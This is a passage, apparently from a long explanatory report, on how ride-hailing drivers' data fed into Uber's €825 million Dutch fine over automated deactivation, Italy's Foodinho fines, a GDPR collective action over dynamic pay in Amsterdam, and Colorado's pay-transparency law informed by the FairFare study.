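In August 2026 the Dutch regulator finally ruled on deactivation. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares. Drivers with low customer ratings faced temporary or permanent deactivation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Since the drivers lost their income from the app, the decisions were significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. The regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions.

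Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said 126 drivers in Europe had been deactivated over low ratings in 2021. That is about one in a thousand of the drivers then active. However, the figure covers only one of the five years and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have been much more common. Rijo (2026) notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the regulator has not published its own count.

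The decision also fills a gap left by the Amsterdam judgments, which concerned Uber's human review before permanent dismissals. The regulator's finding on fraud concerns the earlier suspension. If software alone imposed that suspension, even a careful later review would not make it lawful.

Drivers' reports of lost accounts gave the regulators a reason to investigate, but the drivers could not see what happened inside Uber before it deactivated an account. The regulator almost certainly needed Uber's internal information to show that nobody had reviewed the decisions. CNIL mentions checks and an analysis of the evidence but does not say who supplied it.

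Uber has stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026), and seems to have done so well before the fine. In its 2024 decision on transfers, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens already described exclusion for an average rating below 4.5 as a past practice. The complaint may have contributed to the change, but Uber was also facing the Amsterdam lawsuits over dismissals during those years.

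The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion fine, and equals about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Rijo reports that Uber's earlier Dutch fines also remain unresolved. Large fines on technology companies often shrink or disappear on appeal, as Sterling points out, so the Dutch treasury may never receive the total of €1.125 billion. The 172 complainants will get none of it, whereas the penalties in the Amsterdam dismissal case were payable to the drivers.

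### Foodinho and the couriers' app in Italy

Italy's data regulator, the Garante, inspected several delivery companies without waiting for couriers to complain, and fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021. It found that Foodinho had not properly explained to some 19,000 couriers how its software rated them and allocated work. Foodinho also gave couriers no adequate way to get a person to review an automated decision or to contest it. The Garante ordered the company to provide these safeguards, check the accuracy of its data and prevent customers' ratings from leading to discrimination.

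Technologists at Tracking Exposed, the predecessor of the group Reversing.works, then reverse engineered the couriers' app by studying its code and the data it sent from a phone. They found that the app sent couriers' locations to other companies, even outside working hours. A data access request might never have revealed this, because such a request relies on the company to list what it collects and who receives it.

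In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million, in a case covering more than 35,000 couriers. It had opened the investigation after a courier, Sebastian Galassi, died in a road accident in Florence in 2022. Foodinho closed his account with a standard automated message. The regulator confirmed that the app had shared couriers' locations with other companies. It also found that Foodinho had made unlawful automated decisions, as it had found in 2021. It ordered the company to change its deactivation messages and have people review automated decisions, and banned it from using facial recognition to check couriers' identities.

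The €2.6 million fine had not made Foodinho comply. But in August 2023, before the 2024 decision, the app did stop sending locations while it was closed. The technologists' work may have contributed to this change, and their findings on location data closely match the Garante's. But the regulator began both investigations on its own initiative and had its own inspection powers, so the workers' side deserves only part of the credit.

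### The data work in Geneva

Paul-Olivier Dehaye, the mathematician who founded PersonalData.IO, began working on Uber about a decade ago. According to Swissinfo, he had realised that nobody could reconstruct the company's working conditions without the app's data. His association supports delivery workers as well as drivers. Its alliance with Ben Ali's union gave French drivers technical help that they would have struggled to find among themselves.

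Drivers in Switzerland have similar complaints about falling pay, growing competition and opaque algorithms. Swissinfo's companion report gives a headline figure of 70 Swiss francs for nine hours' work, or less than eight francs an hour, but one figure cannot establish what Swiss drivers typically earn. The Dutch ruling on transfers does not directly help them because it covers drivers in the European Economic Area, which does not include Switzerland.

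PersonalData.IO welcomed the €825 million fine, and Dehaye told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action against Uber to seek compensation for drivers.

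## Can a pay audit support a claim for compensation?

An audit can give drivers a reason to sue for lost pay, but to win compensation they must also show what they would have earned if the company had obeyed the law. WIE International, the Dutch sister foundation of Worker Info Exchange, is trying to do this for Uber drivers in seven countries. Backed by a litigation funder, it sued in Amsterdam in September 2026 with a preliminary estimate of drivers' losses by the economics consultancy Oxera. The estimate suggests many drivers lost thousands of pounds or euros a year. It doesn't establish that drivers as a whole lost money, or that Uber's alleged breaches of data protection law caused the losses.

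### From the letter to the lawsuit

In November 2025 the foundation sent Uber a letter before action, the formal warning that comes before a lawsuit. The foundation told Uber to stop using dynamic pay and compensate drivers, or face a collective action, a lawsuit that one organisation brings for a group of people (Storyboard18's *Uber faces collective legal action over AI powered pay systems*).

The publicity for the letter relied on the Oxford audit and sometimes overstated it. Litigation Finance Insider's *Innsworth funds landmark European challenge to Uber’s algorithmic pay systems* reports that 82% of UK drivers earn less under dynamic pricing, and that drivers lost 8% to 16% of their pay "in the past year alone". The 82% matches the audit's result for 114 long-serving volunteers, from a comparison that ended in February 2024. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) was more careful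 in its *Invitation : Online workshop* (2025), which applied the figure to "longer-serving UK drivers".

ETUC was inviting its member unions to help collect data in other countries, because a court can learn little about pay in Warsaw or Bucharest from records that come mostly from London drivers. The Dutch union FNV and Britain's Trades Union Congress had already taken part.

The foundation filed its claim at the Amsterdam District Court on 2 September 2026, according to Noovo Info's *Uber visé par une action collective de chauffeurs à échelle européenne* (2026). By then the foundation had replaced the Oxford percentages with Oxera's estimates.

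### Who is covered and what they want

The court has published an extract of the summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie (art. 3:305A BW)*. The proposed group is everyone who has completed at least one trip through Uber's driver app since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. The court may choose a different start date. Money.pl's *240 tysięcy kierowców Ubera złożyło pozew* (2026) puts the group at about 240,000 drivers. Its headline says the drivers filed the suit, though most of them may not know about it.

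The foundation also invites drivers from the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), such as Spain and Italy, to sign up. The summons does not cover them, but the foundation has said it may extend the claim to more countries.

The foundation is suing both Uber B.V., the Dutch company, and its American parent, Uber Technologies. It alleges three breaches of the GDPR.

- Uber's software sets drivers' pay and decides who gets each trip without human involvement, which the foundation says Article 22 forbids.
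- Uber trained its machine-learning models on drivers' personal data without a valid legal basis, and told drivers too little about it.
- Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without proper safeguards from August 2021 to November 2023, the breach for which the Dutch regulator fined it €290 million.

The foundation wants the court to order Uber to stop the first two practices and destroy the driver data it has used in its dynamic models. In the extract, the foundation does not ask for the trained models to be destroyed. Deleting the training data would not remove what a model had already learned from it, so the order to stop is probably more important.

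The foundation is also claiming money for lost earnings and for non-material harm, meaning drivers' distress at what it calls permanent surveillance at work and at not knowing how their behaviour affects their pay. Another claim is for what Uber gained by using drivers' data unlawfully. This claim depends less on showing that each driver's pay fell, but the court would have to work out how much of Uber's profit came from the data, which may be just as difficult.

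### Can one foundation sue for all these drivers?

A Dutch court decides whether a collective action is admissible before it considers whether the defendant broke the law. Among other things, the organisation bringing the action must be sufficiently representative of the people it claims to act for. The law firm Wijn & Stael's *Blog Collectieve acties* (2026) describes this requirement as a safeguard for those people's interests. Their interests must also be similar enough to handle in one case.

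Deciding whether a claim is admissible can take years. In another privacy case, a foundation called The Privacy Collective is seeking €10 billion from the software companies Oracle and Salesforce for ten million Dutch internet users (Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity*). The Amsterdam District Court found the foundation insufficiently representative, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. The companies then went to the Supreme Court, whose ruling on 17 July 2026 also concerned admissibility (Wijn & Stael's *De Hoge Raad verduidelijkt bepaalde aspecten van ontvankelijkheid onder de WAMCA*).

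WIE International is therefore asking drivers to sign up, although the proposed group already includes them. Its *Participation Agreement* says it needs the support of as many drivers as possible. Signing also gives the foundation an explicit instruction to claim compensation under the GDPR, which makes its authority harder to dispute. Drivers outside the Netherlands have another reason to come forward, because Dutch law normally binds people abroad to the result of a collective action only if they opt in, whereas residents are bound unless they opt out. Most of the 240,000 drivers could therefore receive nothing even if the foundation wins, because they did not opt in.

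The drivers have a similar interest in whether Uber's software sets pay without human involvement. The answer doesn't depend on how each driver runs their business, as employment status did in FNV's case against Uber, so a court could more easily decide the question for everyone. But the drivers' losses are very different, and Oxera's own figures indicate that about half of the Dutch drivers did not lose money. The court could rule on the breach for the whole group and then set compensation for different categories of driver, for example by city and hours worked.

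### Is the pay for a trip an automated decision?

Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A driver who gets £8.10 for a trip that would once have paid £9 has lost 90p, and could have turned the trip down. Uber's spokesman has already said that drivers have total freedom to accept or decline offers and can see the destination and pay before they choose, Noovo Info reports.

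The foundation can cite the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's 2023 finding that Uber's pricing as a whole determined drivers' income. Drivers who refuse a trip remain in that system, since the same software prices their next offer. But the drivers in that case wanted only an explanation. Judges may examine the same argument more critically when accepting it could mean a ban on the system and compensation for a very large group. The €825 million fine of August 2026 concerned deactivation rather than pay, so it doesn't settle the point.

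The foundation also has to explain why dynamic pay is unlawful if the old system was not. Uber's app already calculated pay automatically when it paid by the mile and minute. One answer is that the old software applied rates that drivers knew in advance, whereas the new software decides what to offer. According to Litigation Finance Insider, the foundation alleges that Uber uses profiles of drivers to personalise pay. Proving this would make the distinction much stronger. Drivers' trip records show what Uber paid but not which data the software used to decide it, so the foundation will probably need evidence from inside Uber.

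Even if the court finds that pay decisions fall under Article 22, a company may still make them if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. The foundation says that none of these exceptions applies, and that Uber never asked drivers to consent to dynamic pay.

Uber's best defence here may be that automatic pricing is necessary for the contract. It could argue that nobody could price every trip by hand in the few seconds a passenger will wait. This is a good reason for automatic pricing but a weaker one for dynamic pricing, since Uber operated for years with fixed rates. To rely on the contract exception, Uber would also have to offer human review, and a button for declining a trip is not obviously a substitute.

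### Drivers in the UK

ETUC estimates that the claim may affect 100,000 drivers in the UK. EU law stopped applying there at the end of 2020, a month after the claim's proposed start date. The foundation argues that these drivers can be included because of where Uber is based. The EU's GDPR covers data processing by a company established in the EU, even if the people concerned live elsewhere. TaxiPoint reports that, according to the foundation, Uber B.V. in Amsterdam is jointly responsible for the data of drivers in both the UK and the EEA.

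This argument is reasonable for the Dutch company but harder to apply to its American parent, Uber Technologies. For the parent, the extract relies on a rule about companies that offer services to people in the EU, and British drivers are no longer in the EU. British drivers won in Amsterdam in 2023, but over accounts that Uber closed between 2018 and 2020, when EU law still applied in the UK.

The fine over data transfers also helps UK drivers less. ADCU's *Fair Pay for All*, which urges UK drivers to join the claim, mentions the fine, but the regulator's decision covered drivers in the EEA. The UK had left the EEA by the time the breach began, so UK drivers may have to prove that the transfers of their own data were unlawful.

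If the court applied British law instead, the drivers could still rely on the UK's version of the GDPR. For most of the period, its Article 22 was nearly the same as the EU's. But in 2025 Parliament voted to allow more kinds of automated decision, which could weaken a claim over recent or future pay.

### What Oxera's figures mean

Oxera used records of actual trips, which the foundation had obtained through data access requests. It concluded that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch dataset earned less per hour on balance, and that their income fell by an average of €7,508 a year. In the UK dataset, 66.7% of drivers were worse off, by an average of £5,337 a year.

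TaxiPoint reports that the affected drivers' hourly pay fell in real terms by €7.15 in the Netherlands and £3.44 in the UK, with the losses starting in 2022 and 2021 respectively. Dividing the annual losses by the hourly ones implies that these drivers worked about 20 hours a week for Uber in the Netherlands and about 30 in the UK. Those hours are plausible, so the annual and hourly figures are at least consistent.

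The averages of €7,508 and £5,337 cover only the drivers who lost money. To find the effect on all drivers, Oxera would have to include those who gained, and the extract does not say how much they gained. If the Dutch dataset contained 100 drivers, the 48 who lost money would have lost €360,384 a year between them, and the overall result would depend on the other 52.

| Average annual gain of the other 52 drivers | Their total gain | Net effect on all 100 | Average per driver |
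|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | −€360,384 | −€3,604 |
| €4,000 | €208,000 | −€152,384 | −€1,524 |
| €8,000 | €416,000 | +€55,616 | +€556 |

All three cases fit Oxera's published Dutch figures. If the other drivers gained more than about €6,930 each, the drivers as a group had a net gain. For the UK dataset, that threshold is about £10,700, twice the average loss. The UK figures are therefore better evidence of a net loss, though they don't prove one.

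The 48% also needs a benchmark. Drivers' hourly pay goes up and down for many reasons, including luck and the hours they choose. Even if dynamic pay had no effect, many drivers would earn less after it began, and their average change would always be a loss because the calculation leaves out everyone else. Oxera could test for this by applying its method to two periods under the old pay system. If that also showed about half of drivers losing thousands of euros, the Dutch result would be weak evidence that dynamic pay caused the losses.

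A driver who lost money can seek compensation even if other drivers gained, so the foundation doesn't need to prove that drivers lost money overall to win compensation for some of them. The overall effect is more relevant to its broader allegation that Uber enriched itself at drivers' expense, which would be harder to sustain if dynamic pay mostly moved money from some drivers to others.

Oxera's percentages apply only to the drivers in its dataset, but press reports have sometimes treated them as national figures. Noovo Info, for example, writes that 48% of drivers in the Netherlands had their hourly pay cut. As in the Oxford audit, drivers with a grievance may have been more willing to share their records. Oxera has produced no estimate for the other five countries in the claim.

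### What would drivers have earned without dynamic pay?

The participation agreement defines a driver's lost earnings as the difference between what Uber paid and what the driver would have received without dynamic pay. The second figure is hypothetical, and most of the dispute over money will probably be about how to estimate it.

Comparing pay before and after the change is the simplest method but a poor one. The claim starts in December 2020, during the pandemic, so the months just before it were unusual. Comparing pay in real terms also assumes that the old rates would have kept up with inflation. Suppose a driver earned £20 an hour in both 2021 and 2024 while prices rose by 25%. The 2024 pay is worth £16 in 2021 money, a real loss of £4. But the driver would have lost the same £4 if Uber had kept the old system and never raised its rates.

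Oxera could instead recalculate each trip using the old rates, as the Shipt Calculator did for grocery deliveries. This would avoid comparing different kinds of trip, but it would miss any change in how long drivers wait. Longer waits explained most of the fall in hourly pay that the Oxford audit found.

Suppose a driver used to complete two trips an hour at £8.10 each, earning £16.20. Under dynamic pay, similar trips pay £8.50, but the driver waits longer and completes only 1.7 an hour, earning £14.45. A trip-by-trip calculation shows a gain of 40p, but the driver's hourly pay has fallen by £1.75. To claim the £1.75, the foundation would have to show that dynamic pay, rather than a growing number of drivers, caused the longer waits.

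A credible estimate therefore needs a comparison group of similar drivers still on the old system, which the Oxford audit lacked. The lawsuit could help, because the foundation can ask the court to make Uber disclose specific records, such as when dynamic pay began in each area and how many drivers were on the road. The economists could then also check whether the volunteers resemble other drivers. Drivers would have to report their earnings from other apps themselves.

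Even a sound estimate of how much drivers lost under dynamic pay might not measure the loss that the law will compensate. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR entitles a person to compensation only if the breach caused them damage. Uber could argue that it might have paid the same amounts lawfully, for instance by giving drivers a proper way to have a person review their pay. If the court agreed, it would compare what drivers earned with what they would have earned under dynamic pay with such safeguards, and it might find little or no loss of earnings. The foundation would have to persuade the court that a lawful system would have paid more.

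Nobody suggests that transferring drivers' data to the United States reduced their pay, so drivers can claim only for the distress or loss of control over their data that the transfers caused. A pay audit can't measure either of these.

### Who pays for the case?

Innsworth Capital is financing the lawsuit. Drivers pay nothing to join and nothing if the case fails. If it succeeds, Innsworth recovers the costs of the case and takes a success fee of up to 25% of each driver's compensation, or 22.5% for members of a union or similar organisation. The foundation will try to make Uber pay both. If it can't, they come out of the drivers' compensation.

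If the court awarded a driver £5,337, the fee could be up to £1,334, leaving about £4,003 before any deduction for costs. A union member would pay a fee of up to £1,201. The agreement doesn't limit the deduction for costs, so drivers can't yet calculate the least they would keep.

These terms are easy to justify as payment for the risk, since few drivers could afford a case against Uber that may last many years. But drivers who sign up give the foundation the exclusive right to represent them and to decide whether to settle. They could withdraw without owing anything until the foundation filed its claim. Anyone who leaves now must still pay Innsworth's share if the case wins them compensation.

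Under the agreement, the foundation chooses its strategy independently and may reject a settlement it considers too low for drivers. Dutch law also requires an organisation that brings a collective action to keep sufficient control over the case, and the court can examine the organisation's relationship with the funder when deciding whether the case is admissible.

### Uber's reply and the next steps

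Uber "categorically" rejected the allegations but said it had not yet seen the claim. Its spokesman told Agence France-Presse that the great majority of fares still went to drivers and that Uber's share had remained stable (Noovo Info). Both statements could be true even if longer waits cost drivers money, and neither addresses the allegation that Uber sets pay without human involvement.

No hearing date or ruling on admissibility appears to be public. Dutch law gives other organisations three months after a collective action enters the court register to bring their own claim over the same events, and the court can extend that period. If there are several claims, the court chooses one organisation to lead them. The class action that PersonalData.IO is preparing may not overlap with the one over pay, since the group announced it after the fine for deactivation. Under WIE International's agreement,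 its drivers would still owe Innsworth its costs and fee if another organisation sued over the same issues and it was unclear whose work had won the compensation.

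## How did drivers' data shape Colorado's transparency law?

In 2023 a Colorado drivers' union failed to win a state law on transparency in ride-hailing. Some of its organisers thought they had been under-prepared for the negotiations. According to Calacci and colleagues, they thought legislators found the companies' lobbyists more credible because the lobbyists could cite internal data. The union planned to try again in 2024, and in the meantime it helped the researchers design FairFare, the tool that collects drivers' Uber records through a payroll service.

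The second attempt succeeded, and since February 2025 ride-hailing companies in Colorado have had to show drivers and passengers what the passenger paid for each ride and what the driver received. The union's organisers say FairFare helped them negotiate. That is plausible, but FairFare's results were less damning than drivers had expected, and the researchers think data plays only a small part in getting a law passed.

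### What FairFare found

The union recruited 45 drivers through its email list, WhatsApp groups and visits to the local airport. Their records covered 76,625 Uber rides from January 2017 to late 2024. Uber's average take rate on those rides was 30%, compared with 28% among 440 FairFare users outside Colorado.

| Average Colorado ride | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's base pay | $13.60 | 55% |
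| Uber's fees | $7.44 | 30% |
| Tip | $2.82 | 11% |
| Remainder | $0.85 | 3% |
| Passenger's total | $24.71 | 100% |

Drivers' base pay was 55% of the $24.71 total, rather than 70%, because the total includes the tip and 85 cents that the published averages don't explain. The 85 cents is probably a mixture of bonuses, taxes, tolls and reimbursements, because FairFare leaves these out of its calculation. Some of it may have gone to the driver.

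Applying FairFare's formula to these averages gives a take rate of 34% ($7.44 of the $21.89 fare before the tip), higher than the published 30%. The published figure may be an average of the percentages for individual rides, as the Oxford audit's 25% seems to be. If so, Uber kept about 34% of what passengers paid before tips. An appendix to the paper gives the average charge as $17.99, but that can't be the full charge for the same rides, because Uber's fees and the driver's base pay alone come to about $21.

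The researchers also dropped rides on which Uber lost money, which raises the average take rate. Suppose Uber takes 30% of nine fares but loses 20% of the tenth because it gave the passenger a large discount. Its average take rate is 25%, but without the tenth ride it is 30%. Calacci and colleagues don't say how many rides they dropped, so readers can't tell how much this affected their result.

The average also hides a large change over time: Uber's take rate peaked at about 44% around 2021 to 2022 and fell to about 24% in 2024, before starting to rise again. Drivers outside Colorado saw a similar rise and fall, so the pattern was probably not limited to these 45 people. The researchers believe that upfront pricing reached many American cities in early 2022. If it did, Uber's share mostly fell after the change, which counts against the claim that upfront pricing increased it. But Uber does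 not publish the dates when upfront pricing began in each area, and the researchers did not try to separate the old system from the new.

Before showing drivers their results, FairFare asked them to guess Uber's average take rate. Colorado drivers guessed 55% and considered 21% fair, while the actual figure in this comparison was 33%. Uber therefore took much less than they thought, but still more than they considered fair. *Revolutionizing Rideshare*, a post from CITP, the Princeton centre that houses the project, says the take rate was always more than drivers would consider fair. The paper contradicts this, since the actual rate for drivers outside Colorado was close to what they called fair.

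### Surge rides and the 53% figure

Calacci and colleagues conclude that Uber keeps a larger share of the fare when high demand pushes up prices. The share it took most often was 38.87% on these surge rides and 27.24% on others. On average, though, Uber took 31% of surge fares, compared with 30% of all fares. The averages could be this close if Uber took a large share of many surge fares and very little of some other surge fares.

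The researchers draw the same conclusion about airport rides, but with weaker evidence. The most common take rate was slightly higher on airport rides than on other rides (28.52% versus 27.24%), while the average take rate on airport rides was slightly lower than on all rides (29% versus 30%).

Passengers paid $5.93 more for a surge ride than for the average ride, while the driver's base pay was only 20 cents higher. However, $3.10 of the average surge fare went to something other than fees, base pay or tips, compared with 85 cents on the average ride. If the $3.10 includes surge bonuses for drivers, they received more of the extra money than the 20 cents in base pay.

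The campaign for the law used much higher figures. In *How Uber Robs Its Drivers*, a video for the campaigning news organisation More Perfect Union, Escalona said Uber was taking "as much as 53%". Samantha Dalal, a FairFare researcher, said in the video that the most common take rate was about 53% on surge rides and 46% on others. Her figures are 14 and 19 percentage points higher than the paper's.

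Calacci and colleagues do not explain the difference. Dalal was describing preliminary research, and the early sample may have included drivers outside Colorado, since a second drivers' group was helping to collect data. The most common value can also change a lot when a few more rides fall into one band than another. Even if the early figure was right, it applied to surge rides, which made up only 13% of the final Colorado data.

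### What the law requires

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024) on 5 June 2024. It requires ride-hailing companies to disclose:

- **With each offer:** the driver's pay before tips, the distance and direction to the destination, and the estimated time and mileage, including the drive to the pickup.
- **After each ride:** what the passenger paid and what the driver received, both before tips, on a single screen. The driver must be able to consult a copy for at least a year.
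- **To the passenger:** the same two amounts, before the app offers a chance to tip.
- **Every month:** the driver's total pay, with hours and miles divided into waiting for offers, driving to pickups and carrying passengers.
- **To the state, twice a year:** figures on deactivations, each driver's pay, and details of one ride in every thousand.

Colorado drivers can use the monthly statement to calculate their hourly pay without an audit, by dividing total pay by all logged-in hours, including standby time. British drivers had to pool their records to get this figure. Colorado's labour department counts waiting time even if the driver was also available on another app.

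The law also restricts deactivation, which it defines as blocking a driver for 72 hours or more. Companies must publish a policy that lists the violations and their consequences. They must normally tell the driver the reason within 24 hours, though they can withhold it after an allegation of assault or other serious misconduct. The driver has 30 days to challenge the decision, and the company ordinarily has 14 days to reconsider. A state-certified driver support organisation, which the companies fund at up to seven cents a ride, can represent the driver. Companies cannot punish drivers for turning down offers.

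The law sets no limit on the take rate and no minimum pay. It does not use the term "take rate", so drivers have to work out the percentage themselves. They also see the passenger's price only after the ride, so they can't use it to decide whether to accept. Calacci and colleagues list more time to consider offers among drivers' gains, but the 60-second minimum comes from a separate law on delivery apps, House Bill 24-1129.

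The two amounts on the screen can also make Uber's share look larger than it is. Suppose a passenger pays $35, including a $5 toll that Uber passes on to the driver, and the driver earns $18 for the ride. The law excludes the reimbursement from the driver's pay but does not deduct the toll from the passenger's price. The screen shows $35 and $18, so Uber appears to have kept 49%, when it kept $12 of the $30 fare, or 40%.

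### How much did the data help?

Most of the evidence for FairFare's influence comes from a 45-minute interview with two union officers in summer 2024. They said the research gave them "a clearer picture of what to debate" in the bill's wording and helped them demand transparency. Organisers also told the researchers they felt better prepared for negotiating sessions. They thought rides with take rates of 80% or more were especially useful because they backed up drivers' stories of unfair pay.

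Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers may have been too kind. The union planned to keep working with the researchers, one of whom was a part-time organiser for it. The researchers also admit they can't trace any phrase in the law to their data. Yet they conclude that the data "directly influenced" the law's language, which is more than their evidence supports.

The team had made a similar claim in June 2024. CITP's *Building on Colorado's Success* said that the team, working with two non-profits, Towards Justice and the Colorado Fiscal Institute, had influenced "negotiations and actual bill language". That post was about the team's interviews with drivers and its analysis of more than a million comments from drivers' online forums, and does not mention FairFare. The researchers may well have influenced the law, but some of that influence probably came from their other work.

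The dates also make it hard to credit the paper's main results with shaping the law. The union received its first report in October 2023, and the bill became law in June 2024. The 30% average includes rides taken after the bill became law, so legislators could not have seen the final figure. If FairFare's averages swayed anyone during the negotiations, they were earlier ones, perhaps including the higher figures in the campaign video.

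Calacci and colleagues found that averages were often less effective in legislative campaigning than extreme cases, such as a ride on which the company took 80% of the fare, because averages hide the cases that anger legislators. The organisers reported using the data only in the negotiations, not in their wider public campaign. When results did not support their arguments, as with the gap between drivers' guesses and the actual take rate, the organisers looked for ways to produce data that matched members' stories.

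Choosing an 80% ride from a large database is normal for a campaign, but it is still cherry-picking. Companies had dismissed drivers' screenshots for the same reason, and FairFare was supposed to solve that problem. The union could now say how common such rides were, if it chose to, but Calacci and colleagues don't give a number.

The disappointing average hurt this disclosure bill less than it would have hurt a proposal to cap the take rate. The union only had to show that drivers could not tell how much Uber took, not that Uber took too much. Drivers guessed 55% when the answer was 33%, which is good evidence that they could not tell.

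The union failed in 2023 and succeeded in 2024, but that doesn't prove data was the reason. The union had another year to prepare, and the Colorado Fiscal Institute supplied its own research. Uber also took part in the legislative process, and CITP describes the company's role in drafting the law as cooperative. Calacci and colleagues cite the companies' input as one reason the law contains no threshold for take rates.

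### The labour department's rules

The law left many details to the state's labour department, and the union's allies asked the department to make the records easy to analyse. Dalal proposed letting drivers download their rides as a CSV file. She also wanted passengers' receipts to keep showing the split of the fare, and the department to have direct access to a database of the companies' records. The Colorado Fiscal Institute supported her in its *Comments on Proposed Delivery Network Company and Transportation Network Company Acts* (2024) and warned of "transparency washing", in which companies improve their image by disclosing data while keeping the important parts obscure.

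Twelve days later the department adopted its rules. Under the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *DATA Labor Rules* (2024), companies may provide ride records as a CSV file, but an email about each ride is enough. A driver who completes 3,000 rides a year could end up with 3,000 emails to copy into a spreadsheet. The drivers who sued in Amsterdam had a similar problem with Uber's PDFs.

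The law therefore made it easy for drivers to check a single ride, but not necessarily to pool a year of ride data with colleagues, so the union still has a use for FairFare.

### Uber's lawsuit

Uber sued in January 2025, three weeks before the main disclosure rules took effect. It argued that this law and the one on delivery apps violated its right to free speech. Uber complained that the state was forcing it to "shout the state's message", according to Wenzler's *Uber sues Colorado over new laws*.

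On 31 January Judge Daniel Domenico refused to block the rules, according to the Denver Gazette's *Federal judge rejects Uber’s challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect* (2025). Law360's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. Moss et al* (2025) reports that Uber had weakened its case by waiting so long to sue. The judge did not make a final decision on whether the law was constitutional, but he suggested that rules about the timing of disclosures and playing down the context Uber wanted to add might be a substantial burden.

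According to Rostain, a Harvard law student writing for the labour-law site OnLabor, Uber argued that the screen distorts the picture because it leaves out reimbursements such as tolls, and the company may show costs such as insurance only in smaller type. The toll example above supports this argument. Uber also argued that a high fee on one ride would anger a passenger even if the company's average fee was lower. But Rostain points out that other passengers will see a very small fee, and a regular passenger will see both.

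Uber changed its app in ways that drivers disliked, and told them that the law meant passengers could no longer tip during a ride. The law allows tips during a ride if the app first shows the fare and the driver's pay. Uber then argued in court that the law had reduced tipping, but it cited no data, and some drivers reported getting more tips. The FairFare researchers began studying the law's effect on tipping, and Dalal said drivers hoped that passengers would tip more when they saw how little the driver received.

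Uber also stopped letting drivers with high acceptance rates choose the areas where they wanted to work. It blamed the law again, and many drivers saw the change as retaliation. Uber had some reason to act, since the law forbids companies from limiting drivers' area preferences because they turned down offers, but it could have complied by offering the choice to all drivers.

Westword (2025), a Denver newspaper, tested the apps in the first weeks. It found that Lyft and Co-op Colorado, a driver-owned app, complied with the new rules, and that Uber's app was buggy. The reporters could not see the driver's pay before or during their Uber ride. That alone did not break the law, since Uber could wait to show the pay until just before it asked for a tip. One ride is also weak evidence of how often the app failed.

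Uber and the labour department settled the case before trial in November 2025, on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025). Three days after Uber moved to dismiss the case, the department revised its guidance, the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion (“INFO”) #23B*. Under the new version, apps may allow tips before or during a ride if they first show the expected fare and pay. The department may also give a company a chance to show that it complies before opening an investigation, and may reduce some fines for faults that the company promptly fixes. The division's November 2024 version contained none of these provisions.

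The timing suggests that the settlement influenced the guidance, but neither side has confirmed this. If it did, drivers lost little, because the companies still have to disclose the same amounts and the department has removed Uber's stated reason for blocking tips during rides.

### Enforcement and the state's data

Any driver or passenger can complain to the department or sue the company. A company that breaks the law may have to pay $1,000 to each person affected and a fine to the state of $100 per violation. If a fault hid the required information from one driver on ten rides, the driver could receive $1,000 and the state could collect another $1,000. Under the revised guidance, the department may cut the state's $1,000 fine to $100 for a one-off fault, but not a recurring one, if the company had tried to comply.

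A fault affecting 5,000 drivers could cost a company $5 million in payments to drivers alone. But the department can choose which complaints to investigate, and the legislature gave it only $164,741 for the first year, assuming the work would need one and a half extra staff. Drivers may therefore depend on their right to sue, which is more useful because a company that loses must pay their legal fees.

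The companies' first half-yearly reports to the state, covering January to June, were due on 1 August 2026. They should include a sample drawn from all of a company's rides, which FairFare cannot provide because it relies on volunteers. They also cover Lyft, which FairFare's study did not. With the passenger's price and the driver's pay for each sampled ride, anyone who obtains the data can estimate average take rates and how much they vary. The reports must also include how many deactivated drivers challenged the decision and how many got their accounts back.

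The reports are public records, but before releasing them the department must remove identifying details and give the company a chance to object. The researchers had recommended monthly public releases. They argued in *Building on Colorado's Success* that the cost was manageable, citing Chicago's estimate of $65,000 a year, plus $35,000 to set up a system for publishing ride data.

The quality of the sample will depend on how the department selects the rides. Dalal proposed grouping them by area, time, type of day, vehicle, and the driver's language and gender, then taking one in a thousand from each group. This would make the sample more representative of the larger groups. But her categories produce 648 groups, and because she proposed rounding to the nearest whole ride, any group with fewer than 500 rides would contribute none. Researchers looking for unequal pay would lose many of the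 smaller groups they most need to study.

The reports also omit the hours drivers spend waiting. Companies must tell the state how long each driver spent on pickups and rides, but only how many miles they drove while waiting for an offer, so the state's data can't show what drivers earn per logged-in hour. The union could calculate this from drivers' monthly statements, which include waiting time, but it would have to persuade enough drivers to share them.

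## How have pay studies been used to win wage floors and bargaining rights in the United States?

Colorado's law lets drivers see what they earn but sets no minimum. New York City has a minimum, which economists designed using the companies' own data. A drivers' union in California had no such data, so it collected its own and estimated pay at $6.20 an hour. People still quote that figure, but it has not changed the state's pay rules. Drivers in Massachusetts and California have since won the right to bargain with the companies, though neither state appears to have a contract yet.

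### California's $6.20 an hour

In 2020 California voters approved Proposition 22, which classifies app drivers as independent contractors. The app companies spent $224 million drafting and promoting it. It promised drivers at least 120% of the local minimum wage plus 30 cents a mile, but only for engaged time, which runs from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. Drivers earn nothing for time spent waiting for a trip, which Uber also excludes from its definition of working time in Britain.

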